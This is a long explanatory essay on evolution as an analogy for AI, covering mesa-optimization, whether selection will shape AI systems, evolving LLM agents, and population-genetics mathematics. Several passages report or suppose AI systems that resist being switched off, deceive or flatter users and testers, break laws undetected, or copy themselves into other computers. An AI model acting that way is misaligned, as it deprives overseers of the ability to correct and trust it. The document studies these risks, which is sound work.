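1. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No ape can work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that lasts the winter, so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. A useful reward had to follow the behaviour closely and also go along with reproduction in the long run. Sweetness did both, and the animal only had to learn how to get more apples.
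2. Planning came later and served the rewards that were already there. Early humans used it to get food, sex and allies. Yudkowsky called this "a relatively simple hack", because it left the old desires in place.
3. Replacing those desires with a single goal would have meant changing many parts at once. The goal is useless without knowledge of what promotes fitness, and biologists themselves have understood much of that only in the past fifty years or so. A creature that pursued fitness without this knowledge would have done worse than one that simply liked apples. Natural selection can't cross such a gap, for the same reason that it can't turn the retina round.

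Contraception then let people who wanted the reward of sex without a child plan how to get it, and none of their desires conflicted with that plan. Yudkowsky was glad of this. He thought another billion years of selection might produce creatures that really were obsessed with spreading their genes, and he didn't want them to fill the galaxies.

### What the post claimed about engineers

The 2007 post does not mention AI. Its main explanation for the splintering is that "evolution is stupid in an absolute sense", and it adds that the first brains could pursue only short-term desires. Yudkowsky imagined a human engineer in evolution's place when planning first appeared. The engineer would write down everything known about which behaviours help fitness, make fitness the only explicit goal and rely on planning to work out how to achieve it. The resulting creature would not invent condoms. He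 added that a human engineer would not have built the retina backward either.

Taken by itself, this is encouraging news about AI, because it treats the splintering of goals, like the slowness of selection, as a defect that a competent designer would avoid. But the engineer in the story can write a goal into the machine in a form that the machine then uses, much as *Creating Friendly AI* proposed. Engineers who train a neural network specify only a score, not what the finished network will aim at, if it aims at anything.

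### The 2019 restatement

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used evolution to illustrate an argument about trained systems. They called the training process the base optimizer. If the network it produces also searches for options that score well by some standard of its own, they called the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that they translated as "below". In the evolutionary example, natural selection is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children may be a case where their standards differ. They dropped an earlier name for such systems, "optimization daemons", which had come out of discussions of humans and evolution, because it made the systems sound too human.

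Hubinger and colleagues also offered a simple model of why a training process might produce a planner. Suppose the world presents *N* situations, each needing different behaviour, and the base optimizer can narrow down the possible designs by a total of *P* bits. It must divide any direct tuning among all *N* situations. A planner can apply its whole effort, *x* bits, to whichever situation it is in, but building it uses *f*(*x*) of the *P* bits. Each situation therefore gets (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* bits. If each bit of planning takes 50 bits to build, planning gives more optimization per situation once there are more than 50 situations. They thought this helped to explain why plants follow simple fixed routines and people plan.

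A trained planner's aim may differ from the one its makers intended, because training scores only behaviour. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of engineers who reward a planner for reaching the door of a maze, when every door in training happens to be red. A planner that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave the same way in training, so they get the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first goes to the door and the second to the furniture. In symbols, training chooses the parameters θ that maximize the score *O*_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the behaviour that best serves the planner's own objective, *O*_mesa. That objective affects the score only through behaviour, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour get the same score.

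Some of the other reasons would apply even if the base optimizer were clever. If a child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Because the toe hurts, the child doesn't need to work this out. Early humans also had no way to learn about DNA from their senses, so their genomes would have had to supply a theory of heredity. A liking for food needs far less built-in information, because the senses supply the rest.

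The 2019 argument is therefore stronger than the 2007 one, and it reverses the apparent lesson about engineers. In a footnote, however, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the biological analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen. They also noted that selection shapes brains indirectly, through DNA, while gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly.

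Later writers relied on the human example more heavily. Yudkowsky included it in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, arguing that contraception arrived during a burst of technological change far too fast for selection to respond to. He and Nate Soares used the example again in their 2025 book. The comparison depends on whether training a network works enough like natural selection and, separately, on whether the example is right about people.

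### How far people depart from fitness

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, thought the view that a maker's aim is not passed on was mostly wrong about people. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) pointed out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Sotala argued that evolution gave people several desires, including for sex and for children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. In a poll from 2022, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. On this account, modern people still act on the desires that selection gave them.

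Infanticide shows that the number of children was never simply a by-product of sex, but it is weaker evidence that modern families are following the old pattern. A forager who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by abandoning a newborn, so her choice may well serve her fitness. By contrast, a prosperous couple may stop at one child when they could feed five. Being richer might help that child raise a larger family, but to give the couple as many grandchildren as five children would, the child would need to have five times as many children as each of the five.

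Sotala also thought it misleading to say that selection was optimizing peppered moths for fitness. Birds in sooty English cities ate the pale moths, so dark ones spread, and when the air became cleaner, pale ones spread again. Selection favoured one colour and then the other, and fitness only measured how strongly it favoured them. In this argument, training an AI to care about human welfare would be more like selecting parents who care for their children, and parents still do.

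One reader replied that the moths' colours did not change at random. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favoured better than any list of colours does. The reader also pointed out that people's old drives persist, though their consequences have changed, and that nobody claims people have acquired new ones.

Sotala responded by separating two claims. He accepted the weaker one, that a drive keeps operating when circumstances change, whether or not it still does what it was for, so an AI's makers can't count on good behaviour lasting in new conditions. He rejected the stronger one, that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable. The reader thought the case for danger needed only the weaker claim. The human evidence fits Sotala's division well, because it shows that a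 mismatch can happen but not how large the next one will be.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) judged evolution by its results and disputed this view. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for an AI's abilities suddenly extending to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Cannell argued that human genes have done very well, since there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and that if intelligence usually led species to stop breeding, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had done so.

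Critics answered that selection does not favour a large population. One described a hypothetical gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more, but makes every member of the species breed slightly less for each copy in existence. The gene spreads, even if the species dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, even if it would have increased the population. Restraint among foxes fails for the same reason. Another reader objected that this standard would count a gene as a success if it cut a population from a million to ten and all ten carried it. It would, because the standard is the gene's relative frequency. This seems absurd only if one assumes that selection favours the survival of the species.

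Cannell's figures show that a mismatch between a process and its products can avoid disaster by at least some measures. But they don't show what people are trying to do. People took up farming and medicine largely to feed and save families they loved, and the population grew as a result.

Soares used three hypothetical cases to probe people's aims. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does more for your reproduction. In the second, your children upload their minds to computers and no longer have genomes. In the third, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as widely as possible. A true fitness maximizer would accept the first offer, mourn the second event and be delighted by the third. Most people would react the other way. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a post from the same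 month, defended the opposite view, though its author later marked it as deprecated. A commenter replied there that parents may love their children because of what selection favoured in the past, but that this history is not the parents' reason for loving them.

Soares used the offers to support only the modest claim that people regularly give up fitness for other things. He also claimed that an AI that valued human good only as much as people value fitness would produce a very bad future. That claim needed the further premise that small differences between two aims grow large when something powerful pursues one of them to an extreme. Human history at most illustrates this premise, since nobody has yet pursued any human desire with that much power.

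### Whether selection could have instilled the aim

Perhaps people lack the goal of spreading their genes because nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. The concept is subtle, because although chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, selection depends on which variants relatives share within the species. On this explanation, selection could reward only things close to the senses, such as sweetness or a pretty face, and those were bound to stop being reliable guides to reproduction eventually.

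Eli Tyre (2024) doubted this view in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, arguing that selection had given many people an abstract aim, social status, that survived enormous changes in their surroundings. The marks of status vary between cultures, and people will plan for decades to earn ones that no ancestor could have recognized, such as a scientific reputation. They will even seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre contrasted this with male sexual preferences, which look much more like a list of visible features, since a man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile does not usually find her less attractive.

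Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain produces social drives, offered a different account in reply. He thinks the brain rewards us when other people, especially friends or idols, feel good as they think about us. Learning then extends this reward from in-person meetings to similar situations, including online ones. This produces much of our status-seeking without anything in the genome that represents status. He doubted that the same mechanism could work for inclusive fitness.

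Another reader suspected that Tyre had the order reversed, and that genes made people seek certain things, which people then named "status." Learning that grooming is a mark of status among some primates does not make anyone want to be groomed. The desire for status would count as a success for selection only if it matched a target that someone could specify without first looking at what people want. Inclusive fitness is such a target, but no one has specified status that precisely.

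Tyre later called his original post badly written and narrowed the claim. He agreed that evolution had not made people aim at fitness, and said only that the usual explanation was incomplete, because selection can apparently produce long-term aims that are not tied to particular sights or tastes. This narrower claim seems right even if Byrnes is correct about the mechanism. But status is still not a substitute for fitness, since someone who puts off having children until forty to become a professor pursues status very effectively while leaving fewer descendants.

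Lacking the concept of inclusive fitness also can't fully explain why people don't pursue it, because they now have the concept. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would be eager to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, yet the banks often have to pay their donors. Evolutionary biologists understand inclusive fitness, but this doesn't lead them to have unusually large families. Having the concept of a goal is therefore not enough to make someone adopt it. This is relevant to language models because descriptions of their makers' intentions appear throughout their training data.

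## The view that selection will go on acting on the machines themselves

The arguments about elephants, retinas and condoms use natural selection only as an example, and they would work just as well if selection never affected a computer. Other writers predicted that selection would shape AI systems too, because the systems would differ from one another, compete and leave successors. If they are right, building one well-behaved AI is not enough, because worse-behaved ones could multiply faster and displace it.

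### The case that selection won't stop

Perry Metzger, who compared selection to gravity, thought there would be selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Since this doesn't depend on DNA or bodies, it would apply to machines too.

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) described two scenarios for what people might lose. In one, people have moved their minds onto computers and can buy ready-made mental parts for particular tasks. Those who replace more of themselves with cheaper parts do better, and the result is a busy economy with no conscious beings in it. In the other, beings that spend time on music, jokes and friendship lose out to beings that only work. Bostrom suggested that such pastimes survive among humans partly because they advertise qualities that are hard to fake, and that minds able to inspect each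 other directly would not need them for this. He offered both scenarios as possibilities, and thought that only a single authority at the top of the world order could reliably prevent them, by changing which ways of life are rewarded.

Biological evolution is too slow to do this to people soon, as Bostrom (2009) noted, but a computer can copy a program in minutes.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, made the most detailed case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He relied on the three conditions that the blobs met (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), which the American biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. He argued that AI will meet all three, since companies adapt models to their own needs, build new versions from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

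He then argued that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads one's own information at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for caring for all cubs would soon disappear.

Hendrycks imagined a company that tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has all the first agent's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will usually do better, and other companies will copy it. Likewise, an agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Careful developers can't prevent this by themselves, because they lose business to careless ones. Hendrycks also expected it to happen quickly, since several generations of AI could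 pass in minutes.

### How much selection there is

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied to Metzger that the important question was how much selection pressure there would be. To answer it, he used an equation that the American geneticist George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, it is:

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

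An individual's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, one multiplies each individual's difference from the average on one quantity by its difference from the average on the other, then averages the results.

In a hypothetical population, half the members carry a trait that gives them 3 per cent more offspring than the rest. Carriers score 1 for the trait and the others score 0, so the average score is the share of carriers.

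- Carriers leave 1.03 offspring for every one that the others leave, so the average is 1.015.
- The carriers' relative fitness is 1.03/1.015, or 1.0148, which is 0.0148 above average. The others are 0.0148 below average.
- Carriers are 0.5 above the average trait score and the others are 0.5 below it.
- Both groups therefore give a product of 0.0148 × 0.5, or 0.0074.

The trait's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.5074 in one generation.

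The equation uses relative fitness, so even a gene that saved its whole species from extinction would not become more common, because members without it would benefit just as much.

The simple form also assumes that offspring have the same trait as their parents. If they don't, the equation needs a second term for the average difference between offspring and parents. Suppose only half the offspring copy their parent, and a coin toss decides whether each of the others has the trait. The second term is then −0.0037, which cancels half the gain. The coin tosses also pull the frequency back towards 0.5 in every later generation, so the gains do not build up.

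| Share of offspring that copy their parent | Frequency after 1 generation | Frequency after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5074 | 0.95 |
| Nine in ten | 0.5067 | 0.565 |
| Half | 0.5037 | 0.5074 |
| One in ten | 0.5007 | 0.5008 |

With half the offspring copying, a hundred generations of selection achieve what one generation achieves with perfect copying.

Hendrycks used the same equation to argue that inheritance requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not exact copying. Some similarity is enough for selection to have an effect, but it may not be enough for the effects to accumulate, as his forecast of increasingly selfish AI requires. Hendrycks himself wrote that Lewontin's conditions make the danger a question of degree.

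In the table, offspring that don't copy their own parent toss a coin. If they instead copied a random member of their parents' generation, the trait would keep spreading, but more slowly. Its spread depends on whether the population as a whole preserves what selection has favoured.

### Corporations, stars and nanodevices

Yudkowsky concluded that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough to produce complex adaptations. He thought selection could do so given all of the following:

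- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance of the characteristics over many generations
- frequent births, so that newcomers regularly make up a significant share of the breeding population
- many repetitions of the whole process

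Corporations compete for limited resources, occasionally create new companies and sometimes die. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into the new companies it creates. If a company hardly resembles its ancestor four generations back, anything selection achieved before then has been lost. Bankruptcy does remove bad companies, but Yudkowsky thought this accounted for only a few bits of the information that makes the survivors good. People supplied the rest when they designed a company's products and methods. One reader suggested that business plans evolved, rather than companies, but another doubted that people copy the plans accurately enough.

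Stars undergo selection without inheritance. A star that explodes soon after forming is less likely to be in the sky when someone looks up, so the visible stars are a selected group. But a long-lived star does not pass on its long life to new stars, so astronomers will never find stars with intricate machinery for burning longer.

The last example is nanodevices, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves. They could copy their instructions with digital accuracy for thousands of generations, which seems ideal for evolution, but the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A mutant would then fail to work. An error in the machinery outside the instructions might still pass from one device to the next, like the misfolded proteins called prions. Yudkowsky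 imagined such an error cutting the time a device takes to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

That advantage would have little time to matter. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even single-atom devices would run out of material after about 166 doublings, which would take two days. By then the faster line would be ahead by about one part in a million. Once the devices had used everything, hardly any would die and make room for new ones, so evolution would practically stop. Yudkowsky found this the most frightening thing about such weapons, because they could consume the Earth and then nothing interesting would ever happen again.

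A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's conditions apply to the evolution of *complex* structures, and that simple changes can be important too. Suppose people build nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit tells them to stop. A single mutation that breaks the circuit could make them multiply unstoppably, without many rounds of selection. Another reader thought encryption would be a handicap, since a device would have to keep decoding its instructions and could not adapt, so competition might eventually favour makers who left it out. Both objections are good. Yudkowsky showed that future machines need not evolve new organs by chance, but a population of machines can become dangerous without evolving any.

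### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. *The Selfish Machine* argues that Hendrycks uses these conditions, which define natural selection broadly, to show that selection will happen, but draws his conclusions about selfishness from a narrower definition, in which nobody guides the selection. Dog breeding meets all three conditions too, but breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and most dogs are gentle as a result.

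Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. The scales include how accurately individuals pass on their traits and how much success depends on those traits rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich add a scale for how much an intelligent agent directs the process. AI differs from wild animals on several of these scales. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent merge as well as branch.

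Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who controls reproduction. People control it for domesticated animals, and an animal that escapes and chooses its own mates has gone feral. By this test AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed one for killing, as people have bred fighting dogs. But Boudry and Friederich see little reason to expect people to breed AI that disobeys its owners.

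The point about tangled descent is weaker than the others. Borrowing between companies is like offspring copying a random member of the parents' generation, which slows selection but doesn't stop it. If companies mainly copy the most successful products, borrowing speeds selection up.

Hendrycks had partly anticipated the argument about breeders, explaining in an appendix that he ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because competition often determines what the person in charge chooses. A manager who picks the most profitable AI so that the company survives is passing on the market's pressure. Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition doesn't have to produce ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators investigate every accident.

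Aviation shows that competition can reward safety when customers can see failures. Hendrycks worries about failures they can't see. He points out that an AI can spread by only appearing useful, for example by telling its users what they want to hear. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has more varied uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors and is harder to understand, which makes it harder to regulate. But they deny that either difference makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

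They also argue that appealing to deception is nearly circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. This counts against the idea that selection created the selfishness. But training might produce an unwanted tendency for some other reason. Testers who discard every system in which they detect the tendency will still keep any that have it undetected, even if the AI isn't scheming.

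Hendrycks and his critics agree that AI systems could well evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. In the essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry wrote that Hendrycks's paper had made him take such scenarios more seriously, while Friederich, who had been the more worried of the two, had become less worried about evolution in particular.

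### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels restated the danger in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, they believed AI could pass on improvements it had acquired or designed, instead of relying on chance mutations. They wanted people to have complete and centralized control over AI reproduction.

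Boudry welcomed the distinction, which was close to his own, but he thought they had exaggerated how near the ecosystem scenario was. He argued this in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a short commentary in the *Proceedings*.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, gave three main answers:

- Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
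- An AI that deceives people gains influence over them, which could help it to start reproducing outside their control.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and have broken into other computers to do it.

Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, without knowing the genetics. He conceded that this carried some risk. He also argued that a language model's deception differs from an animal's, because a moth whose wings fool a bird leaves more offspring as a result, whereas a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

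This last claim is too strong. A single conversation has almost no effect on which models come next, but millions of conversations affect a model's sales, and sales affect which models a company keeps and builds on. Deception can therefore spread if it makes customers more satisfied. The effect is probably weak, because developers test for deception and try to remove it.

The two sides differ less on policy than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. To enforce such rules, regulators would have to know when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026) asked for measurable thresholds in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* and proposed adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI.

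### Selection among AI models

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as what selection acts on. A model can leave descendants through fine-tuning (training a copy further), through distillation (training another model on its outputs), or by serving as a basis for the next generation. Inheritance between models can be very accurate, since a fine-tuned copy starts with all of its parent's parameters. A model trained from scratch may inherit only the data, code and methods.

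The changes between generations are unlike mutations. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied almost two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Models in the same family resembled each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers were making similar changes on purpose. Random mutations would have made the siblings drift away from their parent in different directions.

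*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls selection among existing models Darwinian and the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Developers can also merge several models into one, which has no close parallel in the blobs' simple splitting. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes using population genetics to study model populations over many generations.

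AI models most clearly fail to meet the condition of having enough generations. Even counting minor releases, a leading company's main line of models has had perhaps a few dozen generations since 2018, while an allele with a 3 per cent advantage needs hundreds to spread. Advantages among models can be far larger than 3 per cent, and a variant that leaves ten times as many descendants as its rivals takes over within a few generations. Selection can therefore choose quickly among designs that people have made, but there are too few generations for it to build complex machinery from small accidents.

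A trait can also help one model last longer without spreading to others. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many people were attached to it and protested. Hendrycks had predicted that people would protect AI systems they had grown fond of. But OpenAI did not try to copy GPT-4o's flattering manner into its successors, and it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

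### Two experiments with language models

The instructions people give an AI agent are much easier to vary than its model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

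Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". None of the agents knew the rules or received any feedback.

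In the market where mistakes were expensive, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market where tokens were expensive, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent over ten runs, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Successful prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the second began "You are a silent calculator". Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but the model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones.

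Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. If the rise was real, Claude's rewriting tended to make prompts more careful even without selection, which would account for part of the improvement in the first market. That tendency can't explain the collapse in the second market, where selection favoured less careful prompts.

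The experiment meets Lewontin's conditions, and its result is harmful, but it involved very little cumulative evolution. In the market that punished mistakes, fewer than one agent was replaced per round on average, so the whole population was replaced less than once. In eight of the ten runs of the other market, all the final agents descended from just one of the 20 founders, which amounts to about 4.3 bits of selection. As with Yudkowsky's corporations, an intelligent system wrote the complicated variants, and bankruptcy determined which ones survived. The reader who worried about the nanodevice with a broken circuit was right that a few bits of selection can do damage.

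People also ran every step of this experiment, so it is a breeder scenario. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) is closer to the feral case. It reports that selection made small language models better at replicating, and that in longer lineages, content that affected success adapted while neutral content drifted, as genes do.

The study also explains why capable models are not yet evolving in this way. Its replicators pass on their abilities by teaching another model, which works only for very small ones. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available. Even Qwen3-0.6B could not pass on its full competence within the study's budget. A model could avoid the problem by copying its parameters directly and fine-tuning the copy on training data that each generation inherits and alters. Researchers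 have proposed parts of this method, but the study concludes that lineages of language models competing for computing power and energy are "still far off".

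## Whether evolution and AI belong to one category

Yudkowsky put natural selection and AI in one category, optimization processes, which reliably produce outcomes that rank high by some criterion. The obvious criterion for natural selection is fitness, but biologists have argued for decades about whether selection maximizes it. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson also argued about when to apply a general concept, drawn from a few known cases, to something as new as advanced AI.

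### Fisher's theorem

In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, as quoted in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), the rate of increase in fitness equals the "genetic variance in fitness at that time". Variance measures how widely individuals spread around the average. It can't be negative, so the theorem seems to prove that selection never lowers fitness.

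*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a simple version for organisms whose offspring are exact copies. In this version, type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population and leaves *f*ᵢ offspring per individual, and the average number of offspring is *F*.

- In the next generation, the share of type *i* is *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*F*.
- The new average is the sum of each type's new share multiplied by its fitness, which is the old average of *f*² divided by *F*.
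- Subtracting the old average, *F*, leaves the variance of *f* divided by *F*.

If half the blobs leave two offspring and half leave one, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The average should rise by 0.25/1.5, or 0.167. It does, because two-thirds of the next generation are the more fertile type, which makes the new average 1.667.

This derivation assumes that each type is exactly as fertile in the second generation as in the first. That is often false, because an animal's success depends on what the animals around it do.

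### How average fitness can fall

Suppose some gulls steal food from their neighbours, and their offspring inherit the habit. For simplicity, each gull has one parent. In a population without thieves, every gull leaves two offspring. Stealing gives a thief 0.2 extra offspring, but the thefts reduce every gull's offspring, including the thieves', by an average of *s*, where *s* is the share of thieves in the population. The table shows one generation, starting with equal numbers of thieves and other gulls.

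| | Before | After selection, if fertility stayed the same | After the extra thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thieves | 50% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Offspring per thief | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.669 |
| Offspring per other gull | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.469 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.606 | 1.575 |

Thieves always leave more offspring than their neighbours, so they take over. Once they have, the average gull leaves 1.2 offspring, compared with 2 when there were no thieves.

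Fisher's theorem covers only the step from the first column to the second. The rise of 0.006 is the variance, 0.01, divided by 1.6. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to "deterioration of the environment", and in 1941 he himself constructed a case in which average fitness falls. Biologists nevertheless read the theorem for decades as a claim about the total change, and many dismissed it when they found counterexamples. George Price showed in 1972 that the theorem is correct about part of the change.

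Biologists and philosophers still disagree about what that part means. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses a similar example of selfishness and argues that the partial result is the useful one, because the assumption that each individual acts to maximize its own fitness correctly predicts more selfishness. The falling average refutes only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects to describing the partial change as the part due to selection. Selection made thieves more common, which led to the extra thefts, so it caused the fall as well as the rise.

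Birch is right about the cause, and Gardner is right that the individual's interest predicts which way the gulls will evolve. But sexual reproduction can make that prediction fail too. The standard example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, people with none are more vulnerable to it, and people with two have the disease. Suppose their relative fitnesses are 1, 0.9 and 0, and that everyone starts with one copy, the best available genotype. If they mate at random, a quarter of their children have no copies and a quarter have two, so average fitness drops from 1 to 0.725. It eventually settles at about 0.91, with only one person in six having the best genotype.

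In other cases a population never settles. Birch mentions contests like rock-paper-scissors, in which each type beats one rival and loses to another. Each type spreads in turn because it does better than its current rivals, but no overall improvement builds up.

Mutation can also stop the fittest type from winning. Harris models a peak of fitness from which mutations keep pushing descendants away. If the peak has height *f*, the population on it grows in the long run by a factor of

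*f* × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2)

per generation, where *d* is the number of dimensions in which organisms can vary and ν is the square of the size of a typical mutation relative to the width of the peak. Take two dimensions, and a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation. Its factor is 0.76. A lower peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide has a factor of 1.09, so its population comes to dominate. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest".

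### Evolving to extinction

In *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that selection can destroy the species it acts on. His main example is an allele on the Y chromosome of some mice that makes its carriers father only sons. A carrier passes his Y chromosome to all his offspring instead of the usual half, so the ratio of carriers to other males doubles each generation.

If one male in a thousand carries the allele, about half of males carry it after ten generations, and only a quarter of newborns are female. After another ten generations, about one newborn in 2,000 is female. Carriers are still as likely to mate as other males, so the allele keeps its advantage until there are too few females to sustain the species.

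Yudkowsky gives no source for the mice, and he has probably combined a real case in mice with a theoretical model. House mice do have a well-known stretch of DNA, the *t*-haplotype, that males pass to most of their offspring. But it is on an ordinary chromosome, so it goes to daughters as well as sons. It stays uncommon partly because mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile. The all-male version resembles a model that William Hamilton published in 1967, and some mosquitoes have DNA that works in much the same way.

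Yudkowsky also describes transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. One family, the P elements, spread through the wild populations of a fruit fly species within about 50 years. Most of the mutations transposons cause are harmful, but a transposon that makes extra copies of itself can spread even if it makes its carriers slightly less fit.

Another example is a hypothetical gene that copies DNA perfectly. It would spare its carriers harmful mutations. In a sexual species, their descendants could still acquire helpful mutations that arose in others, so the gene would spread to everyone. The species would then have no new mutations to help it adapt to the next ice age. No known species has such a gene, perhaps because greater accuracy takes time and energy and brings less and less benefit.

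Cancer is a more familiar case, in which cells that divide when they should not outcompete the body's other cells until the body dies. Yudkowsky concluded that complex animals can exist only because they have evolved ways to suppress evolution among their own cells.

In all these cases, whatever is better at copying itself becomes more common. If the criterion is the number of copies, the claim that selection always maximizes it is nearly a tautology and gives no reason to expect eyes or wings.

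### The dispute over adaptationism

Biologists who study animal behaviour often start by assuming that an animal does whatever is best for its fitness. Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked this habit in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Any dome resting on rounded arches has them, though the mosaics in St Mark's Cathedral in Venice fit the spandrels so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of animals could likewise be by-products of how a body grows.

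Gould and Lewontin's complaint was partly about evidence. In 1976, David Barash reported placing a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates most on the first occasion. Barash explained that a male has more reason to guard against a rival before the eggs arrive. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the dummy when they saw it again. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he had not done so.

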